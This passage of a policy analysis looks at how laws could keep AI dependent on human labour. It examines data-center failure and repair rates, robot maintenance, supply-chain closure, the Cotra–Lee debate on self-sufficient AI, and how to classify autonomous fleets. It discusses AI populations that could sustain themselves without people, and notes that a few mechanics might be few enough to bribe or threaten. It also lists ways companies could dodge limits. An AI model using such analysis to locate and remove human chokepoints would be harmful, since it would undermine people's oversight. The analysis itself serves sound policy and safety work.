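The humanoids' June download would probably not qualify, because their manufacturer planned it. Under the regulation, the manufacturer should have considered such changes in its original risk assessment. The download might make the robots safer, if they dropped fewer boxes under the new software than under remote drivers. The outcome could differ if the warehouse's owner installed another company's software, which the manufacturer had not foreseen, and the robots then needed new protective devices.

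The rule works as intended for safety, because an owner who makes a machine more dangerous becomes responsible for it. But it would not cover an update that replaced 293 people without adding a hazard. A limit on autonomy could also let a digital change create new legal duties, but it would need a different trigger, such as a fall in the human work the machine needs.

The regulation's record-keeping would be useful in any case. Machines must log each upload of safety software and keep the record for five years, and national authorities can request it. An inspector who arrived in September could learn that the robots' safety software had changed in June, but not necessarily who had been controlling the robots.

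### Three ways to classify the same fleet

A law could classify the 300 humanoids by the most autonomous mode their hardware supports, reclassify them at each update, or license them for a fixed term. The table is based on an assumed threshold somewhere between operating under remote control and operating without it.

| Rule | January: remote drivers | June: robots run themselves | Main weakness |
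|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mode the hardware supports | Above the threshold | Above the threshold | No credit for employing remote drivers |
| Reclassify at each update | Below | Above, once the regulator has reviewed the update | Can miss changes outside the robots |
| License for a fixed term | Below | Below until the license expires | Can be out of date for most of the term |

An advantage of classifying robots by hardware is that a software update does not change the classification. Remote operation provides much of the evidence about what the hardware could do with future software. If a person can unload a truck using only the robot's cameras and hands, the robot's body is good enough for the job. The regulator would not need to wait for software that could do it too.

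However, the rule would treat a company with 300 remote drivers the same as one with none. The first company would have no legal reason to keep its drivers, even though the limit is partly meant to preserve human work. The rule would also cover machines that nobody intends to automate, such as a bomb-disposal robot that a police officer steers. RAND's suggestion for sensitive settings is narrower because it considers onboard computing as well as mobility and dexterity, but a robot can receive its commands from a computer elsewhere.

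Reclassifying the fleet at each update describes it more accurately, but the effect depends on whether the company has to wait for permission. Under the German ordinance, an owner must report any change to the remote-driving system and may not use the vehicle on public roads until the authority consents. A similar rule would keep the 300 remote drivers at work in June until the regulator decided. If the company only had to notify the regulator after the update, it might have dismissed them by then.

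California is more selective about which changes require a new application. A company testing driverless cars must apply again if, for example, it changes their SAE level, adds a type of road or raises their top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It must declare each car's software version in its original application, but a new version alone does not require another application. This spares the state from reviewing trivial updates. But if a robotaxi requested advice every ten minutes in January and never in June, it would be at Level 4 throughout, so that change alone would not require a new application.

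For an ordinary car, these changes also require at least 25,000 miles of testing with a safety driver. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day could complete that in five days, so a mileage minimum delays a large fleet much less than a small one.

A company could also avoid an update rule by making the change in small steps. If each of 20 weekly updates cut the remote drivers' work by 5 percent of its starting level, no single update would look decisive, but together they would eliminate the work. To catch this, the regulator would have to compare each version with the one it originally classified, not with the previous week's.

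A company could replace its remote drivers with an AI without updating the robots. The AI would send the same commands from the drivers' workstations, and the robots' software version would stay the same, so a check of the robots would find no change. The German ordinance covers this case better than a vehicle software rule does, because it treats the workstation as part of the approved system and defines remote driving as something a natural person does.

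A fixed-term license is the simplest rule to administer. California's testing permits last two years, though approval of a major change to a driverless permit starts a new two-year period. If the humanoids received a two-year license in January 2027 and began running themselves in June, they could continue under the old classification for another 19 months. A one-year license would cut that to seven months. An even shorter term would reduce the delay further, but the regulator would have to review many fleets that had not changed.

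The expiry date is still useful as a backstop, because a company that has reported no changes must provide fresh evidence to renew its license. This works only if the license ends on that date. Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer's update certificate expires after three years at most, but its existing vehicle approvals remain valid. If robot licenses worked the same way, an old fleet could keep running after its classification had gone out of date.

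A combined rule could register the humanoids in January based on what their hardware can do, require consent before software replaces their remote drivers, and make the company reapply every year. The consent requirement would also have to cover other new abilities, such as repair. The humanoids have hands, so an update in September might let them replace one another's worn joints. If the law required consent only for changes in who steers the robots, the company could install that update without asking, and the mechanics would lose their work too.

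## How much human work does an AI data center still need?

The case for keeping AI dependent on people applies most directly to data centers, because an AI stops when its chips stop. Software already does much of the daily work of keeping the chips in use, but people still do most of the physical work.

### The jobs in order of urgency

The main jobs differ in how soon a site would have problems if nobody did them. The times below are rough because they depend on the site's design, spare equipment and luck.

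| When a site would suffer | Human work | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours after a fault | Responding when power or cooling fails and the backup doesn't take over | Servers lose power or overheat |
| Days, if the grid is down | Delivering generator fuel | Backup power runs out |
| Days to weeks | Replacing failed servers, cables and optical transceivers (the plugs that turn electrical signals into light), and delivering spares | Standby machines run out and capacity shrinks |
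| Months | Checking coolant, pumps and filters; testing generators and switchgear, which routes and cuts off power | Faults go unnoticed until the equipment has to work |
| Years | Refitting halls with new servers, power and cooling | Old equipment wears out |

Security guards are hard to place on this scale, because a site wouldn't miss them until somebody broke in.

### Operators and builders

The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53 percent of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier. The most common skills gaps were in electrical work and junior operations, at 38 percent each. These figures measure shortages, not workers per site or per megawatt, so they can't show whether a typical site needs more people than it used to.

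Some of the demand for workers comes from construction. Large AI sites need more staff for major new projects, according to Donnellan and colleagues, and builders are installing gigawatts of new electrical equipment when many regions are already short of electricians. A law on dependence would have to count construction crews separately from operating staff. Otherwise a site would look most dependent on people before it had run any AI, and would seem to lose most of its workforce when it opened, even though it had automated nothing.

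### How often large clusters fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 model, reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. The GPUs in such a training run work in step, so one failure can stop the whole job. About 78 percent of the interruptions had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and faulty GPU memory caused 72.

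The run had about 8 interruptions a day. If the number grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have:

419 ÷ 54 × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 47 interruptions a day

Two newer papers give figures on both sides of this. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a small cluster of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) covers training jobs of two sizes at Meta.

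| Source | GPUs | Recorded failures | Failures per day at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, smaller job | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 29, assuming eight GPUs per server |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 47 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 61 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, larger job | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80 |

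Proportional scaling is rough because it assumes that the number of faults per GPU stays the same as a cluster grows. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings and needs extra network equipment to connect them, which may explain part of the gap between Meta's two recent rates. The B200 figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 17 failures. Allowing for chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 36 to 98 a day.

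Some published estimates are only illustrative. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that a 100,000-GPU job would probably fail within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Real links seem to fail much less often. The Llama 3 training run had 35 interruptions from switches and cables, or about one for every 69 years of GPU operation.

### Restarting a job and repairing a machine

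Only three interruptions in the Llama 3 run required significant manual intervention, and automation handled the rest. By that measure the run was more than 99 percent autonomous, but the measure covers only getting the job running again. If a GPU fails permanently, software can move its work to a healthy machine, but a technician still has to repair or replace the broken GPU.

Salpekar and colleagues describe how this works in Meta's newer clusters. A monitoring tool collects data from all the GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds to find the server delaying the others. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate faults, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. Other software removes faulty servers from the job, and a few standby GPUs can take their place.

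People still investigate the most unusual faults. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including cases where hardware produced wrong results without reporting an error. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and some investigations took several days. This work requires skill but isn't physical, so better software could do it.

The share of faults that require a person to work on the hardware is less certain. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that end when the job restarts on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. Restarting resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, but 73 percent in a separate study of 256 GPUs. The remaining 77 percent and 27 percent needed more than a restart, though some may have needed only a reset that an engineer could do remotely.

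At these shares, between 22 and 62 of 80 daily failures would need more than a restart. If each took a technician two hours, the work would take 43 to 124 hours a day, or about 8 to 22 full-time workers. This rough estimate leaves out electricians, cooling technicians, managers and any fault that doesn't stop a job. Even so, repairing the servers in one of the world's largest AI clusters may take only dozens of people. Most of the tens of millions of people in Cotra's estimate work elsewhere.

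Newer chips may not add much to this work even if they fail more often. *Leto* cites a study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory. But modern hardware is also better at confining an error to one program, so more faults end with a restart.

### If nobody replaced anything

Suppose that a site has 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each, and people stop replacing anything. Power, cooling and the network keep working. If the same share of the remaining machines fails for good each year, then:

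share still working = (1 − annual failure rate)^years

Faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the Llama 3 training run 220 times. If each interruption had ruined one GPU, about 9 percent of the GPUs would fail in a year at that rate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports higher rates for IBM's AI clusters, where hardware failures ran at 2 to 5 percent a month and many needed repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers, 22 to 46 percent of the servers would fail within a year without repairs.

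| Annual failure rate | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent | 91 percent | 75 percent | 62 percent |
| 22 percent (2 percent a month) | 78 percent | 48 percent | 30 percent |
| 46 percent (5 percent a month) | 54 percent | 16 percent | 5 percent |

At the middle rate, the site would still have the equivalent of about 30,000 working GPUs after five years, nearly twice as many as Meta used for the Llama 3 run. Server failures alone would therefore work only slowly as a safeguard.

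The decline would be faster if one failed GPU put a whole server out of use. At the 9 percent rate, about half of the servers would have at least one failed GPU after a year. A failed network switch could also cut off many working servers at once.

Software can make the decline less damaging. In ordinary large-scale training, every GPU in the job must be working. Salpekar and colleagues divided the job into groups of thousands of GPUs, so that when one group fails, the others continue without it. This cut the delay after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent. Meta wanted to avoid wasting expensive chips, but the same method could help a data center keep training as its machines failed.

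### Faults that could stop a whole site

Power and cooling are a more immediate weakness, because thousands of servers share them. When Donnellan and colleagues asked 85 operators about their most recent impactful outage, 56 percent named power as the main cause. In a related Uptime survey of power-related outages, respondents cited failures of uninterruptible power supplies, which supply power until generators start, in 39 percent of cases. They cited transfer switches, which switch the load between power sources, in 34 percent and generators in 28 percent.

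Operators install spare equipment in case something fails. For power, 40 percent mostly install one more unit than they need, and 44 percent install a complete duplicate. But a spare gives lasting protection only if somebody repairs the failed unit before another one fails.

For example, imagine a cooling system that needs four pumps and has five, each of which breaks down once every five years on average. Without repairs, the first pump would fail after an average of one year and the second about 15 months later, leaving too few. If a mechanic repaired each broken pump within a week, the chance of another failing in the meantime would be only about 1.5 percent, and the system would last more than 60 years on average before it was short of pumps. The site would therefore depend heavily on the mechanic, even though the repairs might take only a few days a year.

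A large site has many separate cooling and power systems, so it would probably lose one hall at a time. It could still shut down completely well before most of its servers wore out.

People also cause some outages. Donnellan and colleagues found that 89 percent of operators who had suffered an impactful outage said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. An empty building would avoid some of those mistakes, at least until something broke and people had to come in to fix it.

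### Two years on the seabed

Microsoft tested a data center that nobody could repair. In spring 2018 its Project Natick team lowered a sealed steel tube to the seafloor off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 117 feet down. The tube held 864 servers and was filled with dry nitrogen. The team ran the servers for two years, taking any that failed offline, and raised the tube in the summer of 2020.

Underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land, according to Microsoft's *Project Natick*. TechRadar reports that 6 of the 855 servers underwater failed (0.7 percent), compared with 8 of the 135 on land (5.9 percent). With so few failures, the true failure rate underwater could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24 times lower, but it would be hard to explain the whole difference by luck.

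According to Microsoft, the researchers suspected two main reasons for the servers' greater reliability. Nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen, and nobody was inside the tube to bump the equipment while replacing parts. If the second reason is right, keeping people out makes servers more reliable as well as saving wages. The trial changed both conditions at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

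Microsoft expected a sealed underwater data center like this one to need new servers about once every five years. Until then it could run with nobody inside, but it still depended on people to run the Orkney grid that powered it and to lower and raise it. Lowering and raising it each took a full day and required calm seas and a barge with winches. Its servers predate today's AI racks, which are much denser and often need liquid cooling, so their failure rate is a poor guide to how long a sealed AI cluster would last.

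Microsoft did not continue with the idea. Noelle Walsh, the head of its cloud operations, said, "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world," but added that the project had worked and that her team would use what it had learned.

### What robots can do in a server hall

A sealed site can only tolerate failures, whereas a site with capable robots could repair them. Meta is testing several kinds, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers:

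- Two robots with two arms each, made by Watney Robotics, have been practicing cable work at Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025.
- A Kinova robotic arm switches servers off and on again.
- ABB machines reseat loose components at Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio.
- Older robots move heavy server racks and track inventory at several sites.

The first three are trials. The Watney robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. The inventory robots can struggle with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras can't distinguish green indicator lights from red ones. Workers have to move some machines between buildings by hand. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems. One worker thought a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually remove up to 80 percent of the work in some roles, but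 Helen Oleynikova, the head of Exclaim Robotics, said there was still "no provable working solution".

Cables are difficult for robots to handle because they bend, overlap and hide the parts behind them. Microsoft's CRAFT robotics team has built a tool inspired by chopsticks that slides between cables and separates them. One robot arm holds the cables aside while a second plugs in an optical transceiver. In another demonstration, a robot removed and replaced every connector on a switch from Nvidia's GB200 system, using force sensors to find each port. Handling cables and connectors is better evidence of dexterity than moving a rack, but it doesn't show that a robot could work for months among thousands of live servers. Microsoft describes fully automated data centers as a vision.

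Operators are also reluctant to give AI control of the building, which preserves some human work for now. Only 16 percent told Donnellan and colleagues that they would let a trained AI change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, and 31 percent would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits.

### Why unattended hours are a poor threshold

A law that counted only unattended hours would class Microsoft's tube as highly autonomous, although it couldn't replace a cable. The same law might class a site as dependent on people if technicians still walked its halls, even if robots could do every repair. Repair records would distinguish the two better, provided they covered rare repairs to power and cooling equipment as well as routine ones.

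The law would also need to count spare parts. If 2 percent of servers failed each month, the 12,500-server site would need 250 replacements a month to stay at full capacity. With 2,500 spare servers in a storeroom and robots that could install them, it could replace every failed server for ten months without a delivery. Doubling the stock would extend that to 20 months, even if the robots and their software didn't improve. Once the storeroom was empty, the site would again need people to make and deliver servers, unless machines had taken over that work too.

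## Can a whole supply chain run without people?

Even a data center with repair robots would eventually run out of spare servers. If robots in another building made more, the data center would depend on that building, which would depend on suppliers of chips, steel and power. To find out whether people are still necessary, you have to trace the supplies back until you reach either human workers or machines that supply one another in a circle.

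*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself is the entire economy.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, with their supporting chips, factories, power plants and robots, that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and probably would within ten.

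Such a population would have to maintain its power supply and buildings, and replace them when they wore out. To grow, it would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on them, and build new data centers and power plants. In the long term, it would need substitutes for scarce materials and ways to survive its own pollution and rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

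This is a stricter test than a law would need. An AI population that could maintain itself for 50 years but never grow would fail it, even though people would have lost most of their leverage. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which a few people still do scattered tasks and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. In her debate with Lee, she suggested that weaker milestones would be more useful for policy, such as ones based on how many people a given AI population needs and how expert they must be. She wants someone to map the whole production chain and track how far the number of people needed falls from her guess of tens of millions today.

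In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a different measure, the percentage by which output would fall if people stopped working. Today that figure is 100 percent in every major industry. An industry reaches what she calls "adequacy" when the figure first drops below 100 percent. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow production more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", production would speed up without people.

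Even if AI production reached adequacy and could continue without people, it might not be self-sufficient. If machines alone could make only 5 new chips a year for every 100 in use, while 20 wore out, the AI population would shrink. Adequacy would also be hard to detect, because companies have no reason to hand work over to machines that can barely do it.

### Lee's objections and Cotra's replies

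Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

His first objection is that robot hands have far worse touch and control than human hands, and that a robot may need repair within days, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra thinks the software that controls robots is a larger obstacle than their bodies. Existing robots are already useful when a person operates them remotely, so if she is right, better AI could quite suddenly make them useful without an operator.

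The timing also depends on how many robots would be enough. Cotra spoke of millions, while Lee thought it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. If factories made 10,000 humanoids in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years but wouldn't pass 100 million until the fourteenth year. If each robot lasted only a year, about 5 million would still be working after ten years.

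Lee's second objection is that much industrial knowledge exists only in workers' heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The first point depends on robots entering the plants while the experts are still there. A law that kept robots out might therefore delay the AI's learning as well as the replacement of workers.

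Finally, Lee argued that the last 1 percent of the work is spread across the world. If the chain needs a resource from a mine in Chile, and a robot there can do only 99 percent of a job, someone has to be there to do the rest. He therefore rejected Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these tasks, much as general AI models took over coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

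Lee and Cotra mostly agree on what evidence would settle the question. Both would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. Cotra would also watch which tasks in chip plants and power stations machines of any kind take over from people.

### What closure measures

Engineers use the term *closure* for how nearly a production system can supply itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a NASA study from the summer of 1980. One team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. The team called its central problem closure, meaning whether the factory could provide everything it needed to reproduce.

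| Kind of closure | What the system must be able to do | Example of a gap on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Make every component of its own machines | A robot factory buys its bearings |
| Matter | Process materials in every way that building itself requires | A parts plant cannot refine its own aluminum |
| Energy | Generate enough power in the right form | A plant relies on a grid that human crews repair |
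| Information | Direct and control all the work | People in a control room handle unusual faults |

The system must also make enough of each part quickly enough. The AI population that loses 20 chips a year but makes only 5 would be too slow.

Closure can be expressed as a fraction, c. If a system supplies a share c of its own needs, the rest, 1 − c, has to come from outside:

output per unit of outside supply = 1 ÷ (1 − c)

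A system doesn't need complete closure to run for a long time after deliveries stop. Each ton of outside supplies supports 10 tons of output at a closure of 0.90 and 100 tons at 0.99. At the same rate of production, a storeroom of imported parts would last ten times as long at 0.99 as at 0.90.

For the lunar factory, "outside" means Earth. To measure dependence on people, a law using the formula would have to count human work as an outside supply, wherever it takes place. Otherwise the world economy would already have complete parts closure, because it makes all its own machines, even though it relies on people to do much of the work.

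### Why the last percent is the hardest

Early studies of space manufacturing, which Freitas and Gilbreath summarize, concluded that 90 to 96 percent closure was achievable for particular products. The rest would be "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The optics in a chipmaking machine would be a modern example.

Each gap is hard to fill because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own, which may also be missing. Suppose a factory lacks 1,000 parts, and making each one requires half a new part on average. The designers must add 500 parts, then 250, then 125, and the total approaches 2,000. If each part required more than one new part on average, the list would never end.

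Raw materials show the same pattern. The NASA team calculated that a factory could reach more than 90 percent materials closure by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of output. Complete closure would take 45 kilograms for the team's own 18-element design and 2,984 kilograms for an 84-element mix based on US industry. Designers can thus make closure much easier by choosing simpler machines. The exact figures don't apply on Earth, which has concentrated ores and scrap.

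An AI's own hardware is harder to simplify. Robots and power plants need chips, chips need lithography machines to print their circuits, and lithography machines contain chips. ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report*.

A closure figure based on weight can also be misleading. If a 70-kilogram robot contained 70 grams of chips, a factory that made everything else would have 99.9 percent closure but couldn't produce a working robot without chips from outside. A legal measure would therefore need to list the essential inputs and their sources, as well as give a percentage.

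The missing inputs could become available gradually. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose landing as little as 12 metric tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate it remotely at first, and the industry would progress from making some of its own inputs to making all of them. If industry on Earth developed in a similar way, there might be no obvious point at which a law should take effect.

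### A thousand nearly autonomous suppliers

Even a high degree of autonomy at every site doesn't make a long chain independent of people. Suppose that a chain has 1,000 suppliers, and each has a 99 percent chance of getting through a week without needing a person. If they are independent of one another, the chance that none of them needs anyone is:

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004 percent

Each of these suppliers would have a 59 percent chance of going a whole year without human help. An inspector who visited one might reasonably conclude that it no longer needed people, yet the chain as a whole would need them almost every week. For the chain to have a 50 percent chance of running for a week without human help, each supplier would need a 99.93 percent chance of doing so.

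This seems to support Lee, but little labor is needed. In an average week, ten suppliers would need someone. If each problem took one person a day, two full-time workers could handle them all, provided they could reach every site and knew how to do every repair. Lee's mine in Chile shows why they probably couldn't. But if an AI could guide any local person through the repair, the chain might need very few specialists.

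When a supplier needs a person, production also doesn't necessarily stop immediately, because stocks of parts can cover a delay. Problems at real suppliers are not independent. A faulty software update could stop hundreds of suppliers in the same week, while other weeks might pass with no problems.

### Robots that build robots

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine controls, uses robots to build robots. Machine Design's *Barely There* cites an estimate that FANUC's factory makes 50 robots in 24 hours and can run unattended for up to 30 days.

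FANUC itself makes a narrower claim. According to its *Integrated Report 2025* (2025), it has had robot cells that can run unmanned for 720 hours since 2002. That is also 30 days, but a cell is only a group of machines that a robot loads and unloads. In its company profile, FANUC (2025) describes unmanned running at night and on weekends in the factory that machines metal parts. The 30-day figure may therefore apply to machining rather than to the whole process of building a robot.

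FANUC is still highly automated. Robots assemble new robots, and an automatic system carries the finished machines to their tests. The factory that machines motor parts is automated from the supply of materials to shipping. For some of the company's other machines, people work alongside robots to assemble spindles and heavy units. The parent company had 4,793 employees in March 2025, and FANUC has more than 2,300 service and support staff around the world.

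Closure, the extent to which a system makes everything it needs, is a better measure of FANUC's distance from self-sufficiency than the hours its factories run unattended. FANUC makes its own motors, controllers, castings and plastic parts, but it also buys parts from outside suppliers and keeps a stock of them in case deliveries fail. Its profile lists no steelworks or chip plant among its factories. If outside deliveries stopped, its robots could keep building robots only until an essential part ran out.

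The phrase "robots building robots" can mean very different things. The NASA team considered a robot that could copy itself by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. The team's proposed development program began with a robot that assembled a copy of itself from supplied parts. At a later stage, the robot would start with only metal bars, ingots and sheets, and at the last stage with only ores, minerals and soil. A legal definition would have to specify which of these counts.

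### The toolmakers' engineers

Chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world, but they rely on engineers from the companies that make their machines. ASML's *Customer Support* page lists more than 10,000 support engineers for more than 5,000 lithography machines in customers' plants, or about two per machine. Maintenance and upgrades brought in €2.762 billion of ASML's €9.326 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce.

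ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker TEL station full-time staff at chip plants to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. It says the plants could not operate without this work, and that some experts think advanced tools in China would stop working within a year if service stopped.

A partial test of this question began in October 2022, when the United States restricted its citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants. The Taipei Times reported that ASML told its US employees to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out which plants the rules covered. According to the South China Morning Post, the American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA withdrew US engineers from Chinese customers including YMTC, a memory chip maker.

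Tom's Hardware later reported that YMTC and two other Chinese chipmakers, CXMT and SMIC, were still running their plants without US export licenses, though a lack of American spare parts can make long-term operation difficult. This is evidence against the most pessimistic predictions, but not a full test of them, because the restrictions didn't cover every foreign engineer and the plants may have had spare parts in stock.

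It is even weaker evidence that a chip plant could run without people. Chinese engineers presumably took over some of the work, so the plants relied less on American staff but no less on human staff overall. A staffing count would need to include the toolmakers' engineers, who work inside the plant but are on another company's payroll.

### Automation without armies of robots

The debate between Cotra and Lee was largely about humanoid robots. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expects them to have only a minor role in manufacturing. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, he argues that using a robot with hands to repeat a motion millions of times is slow and costly.

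Drexler's example is a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots that each make the whole product, or a chain of 1,000 simple machines that each make one motion. At equal speeds, the two produce the same amount. But if each simple machine costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, simple machines produce 1,000 times as much for the same money.

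The main obstacle is the cost of designing so many specialized machines. Drexler expects AI to do more of this design work, and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers to make the parts. Automation could then spread rapidly without many robots that look able to replace a person. A law based on the number of humanoids, or even of mobile robots, would not cover this kind of automation.

These machines wouldn't eliminate the need for people, however. If each of the 1,000 simple machines jammed once a year on average, the chain would stop nearly three times a day, and somebody or something would have to clear each jam. Drexler accepts that assembling unique machines calls for humanlike adaptability, but considers this work less important because it is infrequent. Infrequent work may add little to costs, but a chain that needs a skilled mechanic once a month will still stop without one.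 Drexler's machines fit Lee's prediction that specialized equipment will do most of a job and people will do the rest.

### What a rule on single sites would miss

Most rules that could serve as models for a limit apply to a single boiler, ship, mine or vehicle fleet. Such a rule could go wrong in two ways if applied to a supply chain.

Assessing each site separately could lead regulators to mistake deliveries from other machines for dependence on people. For example, a mine, a parts plant, a robot factory and a power station could all be automated, with driverless trucks between them. Each would depend on outside supplies and stop within weeks if its deliveries ceased. But if the robot factory also supplied the mine and the power station with replacement machines, the four sites together might not need any people.

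A rule applied to each site separately could also count the same few people many times. Suppose a law required a human mechanic to visit every automated site once a week, and a chain had 500 sites. Twenty mechanics who each visited 25 sites a week would satisfy the law, but the whole chain would depend on 20 people, few enough to bribe or threaten.

A company could get around a rule like this by dividing its property, much as companies have relabeled vehicles to avoid driving rules. If a limit applied to fleets of more than 1,000 robots, the owner of 3,000 could place 750 in each of four subsidiaries, and the robots would work together as before.

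### Site, company or region

US controls on chipmaking equipment already face this choice of unit, though their purpose is to slow China's chip industry rather than to limit autonomy. Officials and legislators have used all three units:

- **Site.** In 2026 the US government told three toolmakers to halt certain shipments to Hua Hong, a Chinese chipmaker. BTW Media reports that the letters covered particular plants, including one still under construction.
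- **Company.** The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would cover every chip plant run by five named Chinese companies and their subsidiaries and affiliates, according to Rep. Baumgartner's office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*.
- **Region.** The same bill would prohibit sales of the most essential equipment to any destination inside a "country of concern", whoever owned the plant.

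The bill combines units partly because ownership is easy to disguise. A statement from Sen. Ricketts's office (2026) describes front companies and subsidiaries that get around existing restrictions. Rules tied to a place also have gaps. According to SemiAnalysis, Lam may not export a particular etching chamber to China from its US factories, but it could legally sell the same chamber to an advanced Chinese plant from its factory in Malaysia, provided no US persons were involved.

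| Unit | Main advantage for a limit on autonomy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site | An inspector can visit it, and one operator is responsible | Misses automated sites that supply one another |
| Company | Payrolls and purchase records cover many sites, and a regulator can fine the owner | Misses separate companies that work together under contract |
| Region | Includes every supplier in the area, whoever owns it | Misses chains that cross the border, and no single owner is responsible for the total |

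Counting by company would work better if the law treated companies under common control as one. That would cover the four subsidiaries, but not four independent firms that let the same AI direct their machines, so control of the machines may matter more than ownership of the companies.

A regional count would show a shrinking workforce even if ownership changed every year. But it would have to separate essential workers from everyone else, because a region could have millions of inhabitants and need only a few hundred of them to keep its AI running. The result would also depend on the region's size, since a small region imports so much that it will nearly always look dependent, while a larger one may contain the whole chain. A worldwide count would avoid the problem of imports, but no regulator has authority over the entire world.

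One law could use the different units for different purposes. Inspectors would check sites, companies under common control would bear the legal duties, and a national agency would add up the human work along the chain. Each site would have to report its essential inputs and suppliers, so that the agency could count a mechanic who serves 25 sites as one person. For foreign suppliers, the agency would have to get this information from other governments or require it as a condition of import.

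## Should the law look at what machines can do or at what they need from people?

Drafters have to decide what triggers a limit, as well as whether it applies to a site, a company or a whole supply chain. The trigger can be what a machine can do, under a capability-based definition, or which human work a machine or facility needs to keep operating, under a dependency-based one.

Suppose the warehouse's bin-fetching robots are given hands and can change one another's wheels, but the wheels come from a factory staffed by people. A capability-based limit on self-repairing machines would cover the warehouse, but a dependency-based limit might not, because the warehouse would stop when it ran out of wheels.

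### Britain's self-driving test

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if it was designed or adapted with the intention that one of its features will let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so "safely and legally". It travels autonomously if equipment rather than a person controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The result can differ by place and circumstance, so a car could pass on motorways and fail in towns.

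The Act followed a 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The commissions wanted a test that an authority could verify, so they did not tie it to an SAE level, which expresses what the designer intended. They had also found that people working in the field disagreed about what each level covered.

They had particular trouble with the boundary between Levels 3 and 4, because it depends on whether a system can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. That condition can be a stop in the lane, which looks much like the emergency stop a vehicle makes when its driving system has failed. Some Level 3 systems can also reach one in limited circumstances, and a Level 4 system may be unable to after a rare, catastrophic failure.

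The commissions instead drew their line at whether a person has to watch the road, which is a yes-or-no question. A car can still pass the test if it sometimes alerts the person inside to take over. The commissions borrowed SAE's comparison with a fire alarm, which people can hear and respond to without watching it. The same distinction would matter in a factory, where a technician who sleeps until an alarm rings is available but not monitoring anything.

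A limit on autonomy could not copy the British test as it stands:

- The test requires both intention and capability, whereas a limit should apply if either is present.
- A vehicle that drives itself dangerously fails the test. A limit would have to cover it anyway, because a dangerous machine may need people no more than a safe one does.
- The commissions wanted companies to gain commercially from passing, so a company has every reason to produce evidence of what its vehicle can do. Under a limit, it would gain from failing.

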